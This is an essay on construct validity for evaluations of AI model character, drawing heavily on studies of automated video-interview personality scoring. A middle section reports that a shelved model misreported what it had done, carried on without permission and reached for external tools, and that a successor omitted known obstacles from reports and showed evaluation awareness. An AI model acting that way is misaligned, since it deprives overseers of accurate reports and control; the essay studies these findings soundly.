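# Construct validity in evaluations of AI model character: lessons from automated personality assessment

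## Personality tests, automated scoring and evaluations of model character

Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s for attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion or anxiety, and still use it to judge personality tests. Two newer kinds of measurement need the same scrutiny. Employers use software that scores job applicants' personalities from recorded interviews, and AI developers publish scores for the honesty or sycophancy of language models. Definitions of sycophancy differ, but it generally means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Both kinds of measurement turn a small sample of behaviour into a number and name it after a trait.

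Model character means the stable tendencies in conduct that people attribute to a language model. People can use the term without assuming that the model has feelings or a self, but they do assume that its behaviour in one situation gives some information about its behaviour in another. Evaluators have to show that this assumption holds.

### Measuring agreeableness

Psychologists use the term construct for an attribute that they infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. Agreeableness, roughly the tendency to be considerate and cooperative, is one example. If people repeatedly see one colleague stay late to help a new hire while another picks fights in meetings, they infer that the first is more agreeable. Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the set of broad traits that dominates personality research. The others are extraversion, conscientiousness, openness to experience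 and neuroticism, which some tests score in reverse as emotional stability.

Personality is usually measured with a questionnaire. A respondent reads an item such as "I go out of my way to help people" and marks agreement from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the scores for items that indicate the opposite trait, such as "I start arguments", and averages the answers. The result is called a self-report when people answer about themselves and an observer report when a friend, colleague or interviewer answers about them. Job applicants know more about their own lives than any interviewer does, but because they want the job, some will fake, which means presenting themselves more favourably than is accurate to get a better score. The interviewer has less reason to flatter them but may have known them for only half an hour.

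Researchers use a correlation, written *r*, to measure how closely two such measures agree. They express each person's score on each measure as a distance above or below the average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation). They then multiply each person's two numbers and average the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. At 1, everyone's relative standing is exactly the same on both measures, and at 0 the measures have no straight-line relation.

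Intermediate correlations are easy to overinterpret. Suppose that self-reported agreeableness and an interviewer's rating correlate at .40. The two measures then share 16 per cent of their variance (.40 squared). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people in the top half on one measure will also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50 by chance. A correlation of this size is useful for research on thousands of people but gives only weak support for a decision about one of them.

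A score can also be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if somebody repeated the measurement. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable, even though every reading is wrong. This is a mild case because the scale still ranks people correctly, and the error matters only where there is a cut-off, such as a boxer's weight limit.

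Personality scores can fail more seriously, by consistently measuring something else. Bleidorn and Hopwood (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory*, describe an early study of 167 Facebook users in which neuroticism correlated at .18 with the number of letters in a person's last name. Letters in a surname can be counted very reliably, but the count does not measure neuroticism, and Bleidorn and Hopwood suspect the correlation was spurious. The study compared more than 160 profile features with five traits and found 74 that correlated significantly with at least one. Chance alone would produce about 36 out of 160 at the usual significance threshold, if the five comparisons for each feature were independent.

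### How validity theory developed

Psychologists had long checked tests against a criterion, an outcome they could measure independently. An aptitude test for pilots should predict who passes flight school. A test's criterion validity is how well its scores predict the criterion. But no single outcome amounts to agreeableness. To address this difficulty, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that researchers write down what the theory of a trait predicts and then test those predictions. Agreeable people should seem kind to their friends, quarrel less than others, and do no better on a vocabulary test. Each prediction that holds supports both the test and the theory. When one fails, researchers have to work out whether the test or the theory is wrong.

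In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this programme into a procedure. They asked for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which shows that a score is as distinct from measures of other traits as theory expects. They used a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. The table can expose method variance, which is variation in scores caused by the measurement method rather than the trait. For example, people who tick "agree" whatever the item will raise the correlation between any two questionnaires on which agreeing always raises the score.

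By 1995 Samuel Messick was arguing that validity is a single overall judgement about what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified. A test can fall short by omitting part of the construct or by measuring something irrelevant to it. Messick also included the social consequences of testing in the judgement. Critics continue to dispute this, arguing that a test may measure accurately and still do harm, and that accuracy and harm are better judged separately.

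The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly in 2014 by three American professional bodies in education, psychology and measurement, include the consequences of testing in the evidence for validity. They apply validity to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to the test itself. The same agreeableness questionnaire may therefore work well in a study of anonymous volunteers and badly in hiring, where respondents have a reason to fake their answers. The *Standards* list five kinds of evidence, and the right-hand column below applies each to a language model's sycophancy score.

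| Kind of evidence | What an evaluator examines | Example: a sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the items cover the construct and little else | Do the prompts cover flattery as well as giving in to a false claim? |
| Response processes | Whether answers come about in the way the interpretation assumes | Did the model give in to pressure, or did it never know the right answer? |
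| Internal structure | Whether the parts of the test relate to one another as theory predicts | Do models that overpraise poems also give way on arithmetic? |
| Relations to other variables | Whether the score agrees with other measures of the trait, differs from measures of other traits and predicts outcomes | Does the score track flattery in real use, and does it differ from a politeness score? |
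| Consequences of testing | What happens when people act on the score | Do developers who train against the score end up with a needlessly contrary model? |

### How software scores personality

Automated assessment replaces questionnaire items with traces of behaviour. Researchers have used Facebook likes, phone logs and the wording of posts. Job applicants are more likely to encounter automated video interviews, which are recorded and scored by software using words, voice and sometimes facial movement.

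Developers build scoring software in much the same way whatever data it uses. Stachl, Pargent and colleagues (2020), in *Personality Research and Assessment in the Era of Machine Learning*, describe the process in terms of features and a target. Features are numbers extracted from the data, such as incoming calls per day. The target is the score the software has to reproduce, usually each person's own questionnaire result or ratings by people who watched their interview. An algorithm then looks for the combination of features that comes closest to the target. In the simplest case, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The software can then score people who have never filled in a questionnaire.

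A 2022 study by Louis Hickman and colleagues, which SIOP (the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology) has summarised for employers, shows which behaviours affected such models' scores in mock interviews. The models scored people as more extraverted if they spoke louder and faster and smiled more. People scored higher on conscientiousness if they used longer words and fewer words like "OK" and "yes", and higher on agreeableness if they talked about helping people.

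An algorithm trained on many features and few people can easily fit chance patterns in its sample, which is called overfitting. The smartphone dataset that Stachl and colleagues use for illustration has 1,859 behavioural variables, so an algorithm could find many such patterns in it. The standard precaution is cross-validation, which Bleidorn and Hopwood describe. Researchers divide the sample into equal parts, typically five to ten, fit the model on all but one, and test it on the one left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then average the results.

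Cross-validation tests whether the software can reproduce the target for new people, but not whether the target was good to begin with. Software trained on self-reports learns to predict how people describe themselves, while software trained on interviewers' ratings learns to predict how people come across. Tay, Woo and colleagues (2020) discuss this as the problem of "ground truth", the reference that developers treat as correct, in *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment*. In the mock interviews, there was stronger evidence that the scores were valid when the models were trained on interviewers' ratings than when they were trained on self-reports.

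A single feature can also predict several traits. In Facebook data from more than 58,000 American users, liking the brand Hello Kitty predicted high openness and also low conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Bleidorn and Hopwood note that using the same feature to score several traits can raise the correlations between those scores. They describe a study that found this pattern, in which software predicted the Big Five from the language of 66,732 Facebook users' posts. Its scores correlated with self-reports at .35 for neuroticism and up to .43 for openness, which is respectable convergent evidence because different methods of assessing personality usually agree about that well. But the average correlation between *different* traits was .29 in the software's scores and .19 in the questionnaires, so the software's scores distinguished the traits less well.

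### Four ways of measuring model character

Researchers have adopted questionnaires from psychology almost unchanged. They put an item such as "I go out of my way to help people" into a prompt, ask the model for a number from 1 to 5, and add up the answers as they would for a human respondent. This costs very little, but the result is a self-report, so researchers must test separately whether the model's statements about its tendencies match its conduct.

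In scripted behavioural tests, the evaluator observes conduct directly by setting up a situation and recording what the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model from September of that year, includes several. Two fall under avoiding deception of users, one on coding work and one built around a broken search tool. Elsewhere, testers leave a honeypot (a piece of bait) within the model's reach during difficult problems and check whether the model declines to exploit it. The weakness of any such test is that the situation may look staged. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it may be in a test. A model that behaves well only when it has this awareness would earn a misleading score.

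Longer conversations produce more text than people can read, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. In a typical set-up, one model plays a user who keeps insisting on the wrong date for a battle. The judge model then reads the transcript and uses written criteria to assign a sycophancy score from, say, 1 to 10. This method is the closest of these to the automated video interview and carries a similar risk, because the judge model may give higher scores for length or a confident tone as well as for the trait.

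Users also rate models when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers or report a bad one. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a check on hallucinations (confident false statements) in cases that users had flagged. Such ratings are observer reports, with the advantage that they come from ordinary use. They are less suited to measuring sycophancy, because a user who enjoys flattery may well reward it.

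Developers use results of this sort to make claims about the model as a whole. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model. It cited a new set of alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intentions, and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Because "better aligned" is a claim about character, it needs evidence that this difference, which was measured under particular conditions, carries over to others.

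### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Companies now use scores of this kind to decide whether to release a product. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The launch had been due in October. The company's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

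Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One concerned staying within authorised scope, and the other reporting the actions taken during a task. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach external tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

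The observation here is an inaccurate report, and the construct is deceptiveness. A model might report a check it never ran because it was hiding the omission, in which case the score reflects dishonesty, or because it had lost track of a long task, in which case the score reflects poor record-keeping. The difference may hardly matter for the release decision, since the user gets a false report either way and OpenAI had good reason to hold the model back. But it matters a great deal for deciding whether the model is "deceptive", predicting what it would do in a new situation, and choosing a remedy.

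Seven weeks later OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model and includes a test named "Blocker Deception". This model did reach the public. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the company's main findings that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so interprets similar scores as a decline. That may be right, but evaluation awareness alone doesn't establish it. Evaluators would have to show that the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, and by how much.

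## A full validation of an automated personality score, step by step

*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021), the mock-interview study that SIOP summarised for employers, tested the same scores in several ways, and the results did not all agree. The researchers wanted to know whether software that scores the Big Five from a recorded interview would give the same person a similar score twice, and whether software built on one set of interview questions would still work on another. The questions often change in practice, since some vendors train their software on one set and then let each employer write its own.

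### The interviews and the models

The researchers collected 1,073 usable interviews in three samples. The first came from 324 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They talked for about three minutes on loose prompts, such as a dream job or a time when things went wrong. The second was 432 undergraduates, who introduced themselves and then described a time they had shown leadership and a time they had worked well in a team. In the third, 317 undergraduates answered five questions, each written to bring out one of the Big Five. For agreeableness, the researchers asked about a co-worker who wanted help with a project when the student had their own work to do. Nobody was applying for a job, though many students re-recorded their answers to make a better impression. A further 99 undergraduates gave the same interview twice, 16 days apart on average,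 so the researchers could test whether the scores repeated.

Hickman and colleagues used two training targets. One was the participants' own answers to a personality questionnaire, of which 841 were usable. The other was the average rating from three to seven people who watched each video and filled in a ten-item questionnaire about the person in it. The researchers call these ratings "interviewer-reports", although the raters only watched recordings.

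Software then transcribed the speech and counted words and two-word phrases. It also measured pitch, loudness and speaking rate, and tracked head position and 19 facial movements. For each of the five traits in each of the three samples, the researchers fitted one model to the self-reports and one to the raters' scores, for a total of 30. They used elastic net regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum of features. To reduce overfitting, it shrinks the weights and can set many of them to zero.

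Ordinary cross-validation can still slightly overstate how well such a model performs. Elastic net has two settings that control how and how much it shrinks the weights. If researchers choose the settings that work best on the held-out people, those people no longer provide an independent test. Hickman and colleagues therefore put one cross-validation inside another. They held out a tenth of the sample, chose the settings by a separate ten-part cross-validation on the other nine tenths, fitted the model, and only then scored the held-out people.

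### Agreement with the target

On held-out people from the same sample, the models trained on raters' scores correlated with those scores at .40 on average, while the models trained on self-reports correlated with self-reports at .12.

The researchers judged whether .40 was good enough by a standard from automated essay marking, which requires software to agree with human markers about as well as one human marker agrees with another. Agreement between single raters averaged .46 in the first sample and .27 in the third. Extraversion, at .65, easily met the standard in all three samples, while emotional stability, at .27, fell short.

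Noise in the human ratings lowers these correlations. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. In the third sample, the raters' openness scores had a reliability of .49, so the observed correlation of .41 becomes .41 ÷ √.49, or .59. The corrected figure estimates how well the software's scores would match the average rating from a very large panel of similar raters. The correction does not remove errors about the trait that all the raters share.

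### Four numbers from one matrix

Agreement with the raters doesn't show whether the software can tell one trait from another. The researchers tested this with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which can be illustrated with just two traits. The correlations below come from models trained on the raters' scores in the second sample and applied to the people in the first.

| | Software: extraversion | Software: conscientiousness | Raters: extraversion |
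|---|---|---|---|
| Software: conscientiousness | .51 | | |
| Raters: extraversion | .64 | .35 | |
| Raters: conscientiousness | .18 | .50 | .21 |

Hickman and colleagues reduce each matrix to four indices, ignoring minus signs when they average correlations between different traits:

- C1, the convergence index, is the mean correlation between the same trait measured by different methods.
- D1 is C1 minus the mean correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
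- D2 is C1 minus the mean correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
- Method variance is D1 minus D2. This equals the extra correlation between different traits when one method measures both.

In the two-trait example, C1 is .57, the mean of .64 and .50. Different traits measured by different methods correlate at .265 on average (the mean of .35 and .18), so D1 is .57 − .265, or .305. Different traits measured by the same method correlate at .36 on average (the mean of .51 and .21), so D2 is .57 − .36, or .21. Method variance is D1 − D2, or .095.

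All of these look good, but the .51 deserves attention. The raters' scores for extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at only .21, while the software's scores for the same people correlated much more strongly. Word count is a likely cause. A higher word count raised the score in every rater-trained model of either trait, so people who talked at length scored higher on both.

The averages over all five traits, for held-out people in the three samples, were as follows.

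| Models trained on | C1 | D1 | D2 | Method variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' scores | .40 | .20 | .09 | .11 |
| Self-reports | .12 | .04 | −.05 | .09 |

Working backwards from these gives the underlying correlations. For the rater-trained models, different traits correlated at .20 across methods (.40 − .20) and at .31 within one method (.40 − .09). Both are lower than the .40 for a single trait across methods, as they should be. For the self-report models, different traits correlated at .08 across methods and .17 within one method, compared with a C1 of .12. The negative D2 means that two different traits measured in the same way were more closely related than one trait measured in two ways.

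Method variance was nearly the same for both kinds of model, so it can't explain the difference between them. The self-report models failed because they barely converged with any other measure. An evaluator who reported only "low method variance" could make a useless score look good.

D2 depends on both the human measure and the software because it averages the overlap within each. In the first sample, the self-report models had a D2 of −.15, which rose to −.03 when the researchers recalculated it using only the overlap among the software's scores. Much of the overlap had been in the questionnaires, where people's answers about different traits correlated at about .30. The same recalculation was less favorable to the third sample's rater-trained models, giving them a D2 of .00.

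Human interviewers do not set an especially high standard. Hickman and colleagues compare the software with a 2005 study by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, in which people scored structured interviews for personality. Those scores had a C1 of .32, a D2 of −.11 and method variance of .23, all worse than the software's averages when it learned from raters. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because the 2005 scores covered narrower traits, some of which should in theory overlap more than the Big Five do.

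### Repeat interviews

For the 99 students who took the same interview twice, the correlation between first and second scores averaged .50 for the rater-trained models and .46 for the self-report models. Scores from personality questionnaires are usually much more stable, and Hickman and colleagues cite correlations of .63 to .83 over six years. They also cite correlations of only .26 to .35 for conventional interviews held a year apart, perhaps partly because candidates tell different stories the second time.

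On this evidence, the two training targets look about equally good. In a harder test, the researchers correlated one model's scores for the first interview with scores for the second interview from a model trained on a different sample. Psychologists call this correlation the generalized coefficient of equivalence and stability. If both models measure extraversion, it shouldn't matter much which one does the scoring. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was about .35 for the models trained on raters' judgments and .08 for those trained on self-reports.

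The agreeableness model built on the second sample's self-reports did far better on one test than on the other. Its scores for the first and second interviews correlated at .85, which would be excellent for a questionnaire. But its scores correlated at only .06 and .21 with those of the corresponding models from the other samples, and at .10 with self-reported agreeableness in new samples. The model measured something stable about how people talk or behave on camera, but there is almost no sign that it was the agreeableness they reported.

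The choice of features also affected repeatability. The rater-trained models' retest correlations averaged between .56 and .63 in an earlier version of the study, when the researchers measured what people said only by categories of words, such as words expressing anxiety. Adding individual words and phrases lowered the correlations to around .50. Hickman and colleagues suggest that particular words vary more between occasions than categories do, especially when the question lets people talk about different events.

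### New questions, and a table by trait

To test whether the models would transfer, the researchers applied each one to the two other large samples, whose members had answered different questions. The rater-trained models lost very little, with average C1 going from .40 to .37 and D2 from .09 to .06. The self-report models' average C1 fell from .12 to .07, and the researchers stopped validating them because there is nothing further to validate in a score that doesn't converge with its own target.

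An average of .37 conceals large differences between traits. These are the results for the rater-trained models.

| Trait | Agreement with raters, same questions | Agreement with raters, new questions | Same model, two interviews | Different models, two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .65 | .64 | .70 | .66 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .44 | .65 | .53 |
| Openness | .35 | .29 | .52 | .31 |
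| Agreeableness | .34 | .26 | .43 | .19 |
| Emotional stability | .27 | .21 | .23 | .05 |

An employer who bought this system as "a Big Five assessment" would get a good measure of how extraverted people seem, a usable measure of conscientiousness, and an emotional stability score that depends mostly on the software version. Any report that gives a validity figure for a whole battery of traits should also give one for each trait.

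The transfer test has a weakness that Hickman and colleagues acknowledge. Both the questions and the people changed between the first sample, which was made up of online workers, and the others, which were made up of students. Only the comparison between the two student samples held the population constant. The models also relied on different cues. What people said carried 17.5 per cent of the weight in the first sample's extraversion model and 60 per cent in the third's, with voice and face making up the rest. The scores still agreed well, presumably because extraverted people tend to be talkative, loud and cheerful all at once, so different cues lead to similar scores.

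### Grades and test scores

A personality score should also relate to things outside the interview. Participants in the two student samples reported their grades and their scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Based on earlier research, Hickman and colleagues expected a strong link between conscientiousness and grades, and only weak and inconsistent links for extraversion.

The rater-trained models only partly fitted these expectations. Their conscientiousness scores correlated with high-school grades at .09 to .21 and with university grades at −.05 to .11. In every comparison, their extraversion scores predicted high-school grades at least as well as their conscientiousness scores did. Their agreeableness scores fitted better. They correlated negatively with SAT maths scores (−.12 to −.25), as did students' own ratings of their agreeableness (−.24 and −.21).

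The software's conscientiousness scores also correlated with SAT verbal results, which they probably shouldn't have. The correlations were .10 to .19 for the software's scores, .17 and .19 for the raters' scores, and −.01 and .06 for self-reports. The software also gave people higher conscientiousness scores for using long words. It looks as though articulate students struck the raters as conscientious and the software learned to reproduce their judgments, though the study wasn't designed to test this.

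Hickman and colleagues treat the academic results as initial support for the scores. In the second sample, adding the software's scores to the self-reports and raters' scores explained a further 2 to 3 per cent of the variance in high-school grades and 6 to 7 per cent in SAT maths. In the third sample, no such gain was statistically significant. The researchers had no job-performance data, which they say employers would need to justify using the scores in hiring.

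### Identity and reputation

The training target mattered so much because the two kinds of report draw on different information. A rater who watches a seven-minute video relies on the same smiles and loud voice that the software measures. People answering a questionnaire about themselves also draw on thoughts that the video doesn't record. Hickman and colleagues explain the result with David Funder's realistic accuracy model. Under this model, a judgement of personality is accurate only if behaviour relevant to the trait is available to the judge, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. If an interview contains no behaviour related to whether a person pays bills on time, a better algorithm won't be able to infer it from the video.

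The human raters also had trouble matching self-reports. Their scores agreed with self-reports at .33 for extraversion but only .09 for conscientiousness, and at about .21 across the five traits, which makes the self-report models' .07 on new samples less surprising. Small samples may also have lowered the models' agreement. Each model learned from between 170 and 382 people, whereas the Facebook language software described earlier, which agreed with self-reports far better, drew on more than 66,000.

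The psychologist Robert Hogan distinguished identity, how people see themselves, from reputation, how others see them. Software trained on raters' scores measures reputation, but only as judged by strangers from a few minutes of video. That may be what an employer wants to know about a receptionist, though it is less useful for a night-shift technician who works alone.

It also changes the meaning of the .40. The raters and the software worked from the same recordings, so their agreement is much weaker convergent evidence than the software's agreement with a colleague who had known the person for ten years would be. If raters tend to judge by looks, software trained on their scores can learn to do the same, even with new people and new questions. Hickman and colleagues mention shared stereotypes about appearance as one possible reason the rater-trained models transferred so well, though they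 add that some apparent rater errors could reflect real links between traits. Developers of judge models face the same problem. A judge model that agrees with human labels on the same transcripts has reproduced readers' impressions of the conversation, and somebody still has to check whether those impressions are right.

Stevenor and colleagues came closer to such a check. They trained models on ratings from low-stakes interviews, then scored 107 people in high-stakes ones and compared the results with ratings from the interviewers, the applicants and their references. The software's scores were closest to the interviewers' ratings. None of the measures, human or automated, separated the traits well, and every software score except emotional stability correlated strongly with how many words the applicant had spoken. A second study found weak to moderate correlations between the scores and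 supervisors' later ratings of job performance. These were not statistically significant, but with only 25 people the study was unlikely to settle whether the scores predict performance.

### Larger samples, real applicants and a review

Training on self-reports can work much better than it did in the mock interviews. Fan and colleagues (2023) studied 1,444 undergraduates who chatted online with an AI firm's chatbot. They trained software to infer the students' questionnaire scores from what the students wrote. For people outside the training data, the inferred scores correlated with the self-reports at .48 on average. The larger sample probably helped, and asking people about themselves may have helped too.

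However, the inferred scores for different traits correlated with one another at .35, which is .13 below the convergent correlation. Fan and colleagues describe the discriminant validity as relatively poor and the criterion validity as low, although the scores improved on the questionnaire's predictions in some analyses. Auburn University stated in its announcement, *Auburn professor’s research shows artificial intelligence chatbot can effectively measure one’s personality* (2023), that the chatbot can infer traits "as well as or better than" self-report measures, a stronger claim than the low criterion validity can support.

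Evidence from real applicants comes mainly from companies with access to them. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, trained software on human ratings of job applicants. The software scored 15 workplace competencies, such as problem solving and dependability, using only the words of the answers, not voice or face. On average, the scores correlated at .66 with other measures of the same competency and at .72 on retest, both well above the averages in the mock interviews.

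Liff and colleagues also report an average correlation of .58 as discriminant evidence, which is high. In their abstract, they don't specify whether this is the correlation between the software's scores on different competencies or between the software's scores and human ratings of different competencies. Subtracting it from .66 gives .08 either way, but the result resembles D2, calculated for the software alone, in the first case and is D1 in the second. Some overlap is reasonable because several of the 15 competencies concern working with people and should correlate. But with such a small margin, an employer should be wary of reading much into an applicant scoring well on one competency and badly on another.

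Across five organisations, the scores correlated with job outcomes at .24. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 applicants in the top half on the score would end up in the top half on the outcome, compared with 50 by chance. That improvement can be useful over thousands of hires. Four of the five authors work for HireVue, which sells automated video interviews. That explains how they obtained data that university researchers rarely see, and it is also a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

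Published accuracy figures in this field are often probably too high for a more basic reason, which is that the software may not have been tested on separate data. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 papers on inferring personality from digital records and found that only 20 per cent declared separate data for training, for choosing between models and for the final test. Some popular datasets also make a fair test difficult. One consists of 10,000 clips cut from about 3,000 YouTube videos, with strangers' ratings of each clip, and more than 80 per cent of the test clips come from videos that also supplied training clips. Software could do well on these test clips by recognising the person or the background.

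Novikov and colleagues put the credible upper limit for agreement with self-reports, among papers that kept their data separate, at .42 to .48, depending on the trait. Two different Big Five questionnaires usually agree at .6 to .9. Novikov and colleagues, who worked at a company called Humanteq, conclude that inferred scores can't simply replace questionnaire scores, and that nobody should assume the two predict the same life outcomes. The few studies that tested more than agreement with self-reports found inferred traits less stable over time and less distinct from one another.

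### Language models as scorers

In zero-shot scoring, a language model scores interview answers from instructions alone, with no scored examples from past applicants, which removes the most laborious part of the procedure. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, using interviews that a chatbot conducted with 130 students and 88 working adults. The chatbot asked 15 questions about past behaviour, three for each trait. Three people rated every answer against written descriptions of weak and strong responses, and the researchers gave the same descriptions to Meta's Llama 3.1. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at .68 for the students and about .73 for the working adults. Models that the researchers had trained on human ratings reached .55 and .66.

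Sylvara and colleagues then calculated the four indices across self-reports, human ratings and both kinds of automated score. For the students, C1 was .404, D1 was .196 and method variance was .142. For the working adults, the figures were .427, .110 and .245. They report a single D2 of −.074, which is inconsistent with these figures. D2 equals D1 minus method variance, so it should be .054 for the students and −.135 for the working adults. The groups need separate values because traits outweighed methods among the students, while methods outweighed traits among the working adults. This quick check is worth making on any evaluation that reports all four indices.

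People also gave the chatbot much shorter answers, averaging 48 words, compared with 166 when human interviewers had earlier questioned 203 working adults in Switzerland. Sylvara and colleagues think the short answers gave the raters and the software too little information. Some of the gap is probably because people typed their answers to the chatbot, while the Swiss participants spoke theirs.

Other results with language models appear to conflict. In Couvillion (2025), a doctoral dissertation at Auburn, language models scored workplace competencies better than purpose-trained predictive models did, on both convergent and discriminant evidence. But in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, zero-shot scoring performed worst of the methods compared, and agreement with self-reports improved with more sophisticated models and closer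 tailoring to the task. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) found that every correlation with participants' measured traits was below .26, and that prompting the models to reason step by step barely helped.

Much of the disagreement comes from the training target. Language models do well when compared with human judgements of the same text, as in the chatbot interviews, but tend to do worse when compared with people's own questionnaire answers. *Unpacking the Validity* includes both targets, and agreement rose to .83 when the target was a direct evaluation of the text. A better model can extract more from the transcript, but only from what the applicant included.

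Researchers can now compare the two targets directly on one dataset. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, recorded 646 people applying for a fictitious management traineeship and collected both self-reports and ratings by trained psychologists. In their first tests, the words alone supplied most of the usable information, and adding sound and video improved the results only modestly. The traits they measured include honesty-humility, which covers sincerity and fairness and is not a separate trait in the Big Five. To assess it, they asked applicants how they usually behave when a professional decision could affect their own status or pay. A psychologist who rates honesty from the answer therefore depends on the applicant describing their own conduct honestly.

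## Stating what a score claims and defining the trait

An evaluator can't check a claim about a model until somebody has written it down. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, describes two steps. The first is to state what a score means and how people will use it, and the second is to test the assumptions that lead from the answers to that conclusion. Kane usually names four of these assumptions, or inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, quote Kane's description of the four "as examples and not as a checklist", so an evaluator can add others where a claim depends on them.

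### From 200 prompts to a release decision

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 prompts in which a user says something mistaken or asks for praise of weak work. A judge model marks 16 of the 200 answers as sycophantic. The developer had decided to release the model if the rate was below 10 per cent, so it treats 8 per cent as a pass. The table lists the assumptions behind that decision. Its kinds of evidence follow *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for people who assess doctors and nurses.

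| Inference | What the developer assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge model marked the right answers | Clear marking criteria, and agreement with trained human readers |
| Generalisation | Another 200 prompts of the same kind would give about the same rate | How the developer chose the prompts, how many it used, and how far the rate varies between sets |
| Extrapolation | The model treats real users as it treats the test prompts | Realistic prompts, and a comparison with real conversations |
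| Decision | A rate below 10 per cent is a good reason to release | A justification for the limit, and what happens to users afterwards |

Scoring errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the judge model catches 90 per cent of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable ones. If a share *p* of the answers is sycophantic, the judge flags .90*p* + .05(1 − *p*) of them. If it flagged 16 of 200 answers, or .08, then *p* is about .035. That is about 7 sycophantic answers, so around 10 of the 16 flags were false alarms. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) points out that inaccurate automated scoring weakens the whole argument, however good the other evidence is.

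Even with perfect marking, 16 out of 200 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 5 to 13 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), a range that includes the 10 per cent limit. The calculation assumes 200 independent prompts, so a developer who wrote 20 and reworded each one ten times has much less information. The inference from the sample to the long-run rate is called "generalisation", which machine-learning researchers may misread because they usually use the word for a model's ability to handle new data. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains the difference.

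A developer who extrapolates from a test score to real use needs data from outside the test. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from real use of Anthropic's Claude models. The sycophancy rate was 18 per cent in conversations in which the user pushed back and 9 per cent in the rest. A developer who tests only single prompts could easily underestimate how sycophantic a model is when users push back.

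The decision can still be wrong when the other three inferences hold. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it often leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. Similarly, a developer might measure sycophancy accurately but set a limit unrelated to harm. Some critics, including Cizek in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, would judge a score's meaning and its use separately, but the developer needs support for both.

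Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks. Like Kane, they compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the conclusion can fail too, so evaluators should work on the weakest. Evaluators can also make a weaker claim. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, from newly collected pictures, models scored about 11 to 14 per cent worse but stayed in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives stronger support to claims about which model is better than to claims about exact error rates. For sycophancy, replacing "8 per cent" with "less sycophantic than our last model" works only if different tests rank models similarly, and at least two sycophancy tests rank them differently.

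### Does a model need to have traits?

So far, the developer has claimed only that the model will behave acceptably. Saying that the model *is* or isn't sycophantic adds the claim that a lasting tendency produced its answers. Researchers who validate language exams add a separate step for this claim, called the explanation inference. Raymond and colleagues trace this step to Kane's view that it is a mistake to simply assume that a trait explains behaviour.

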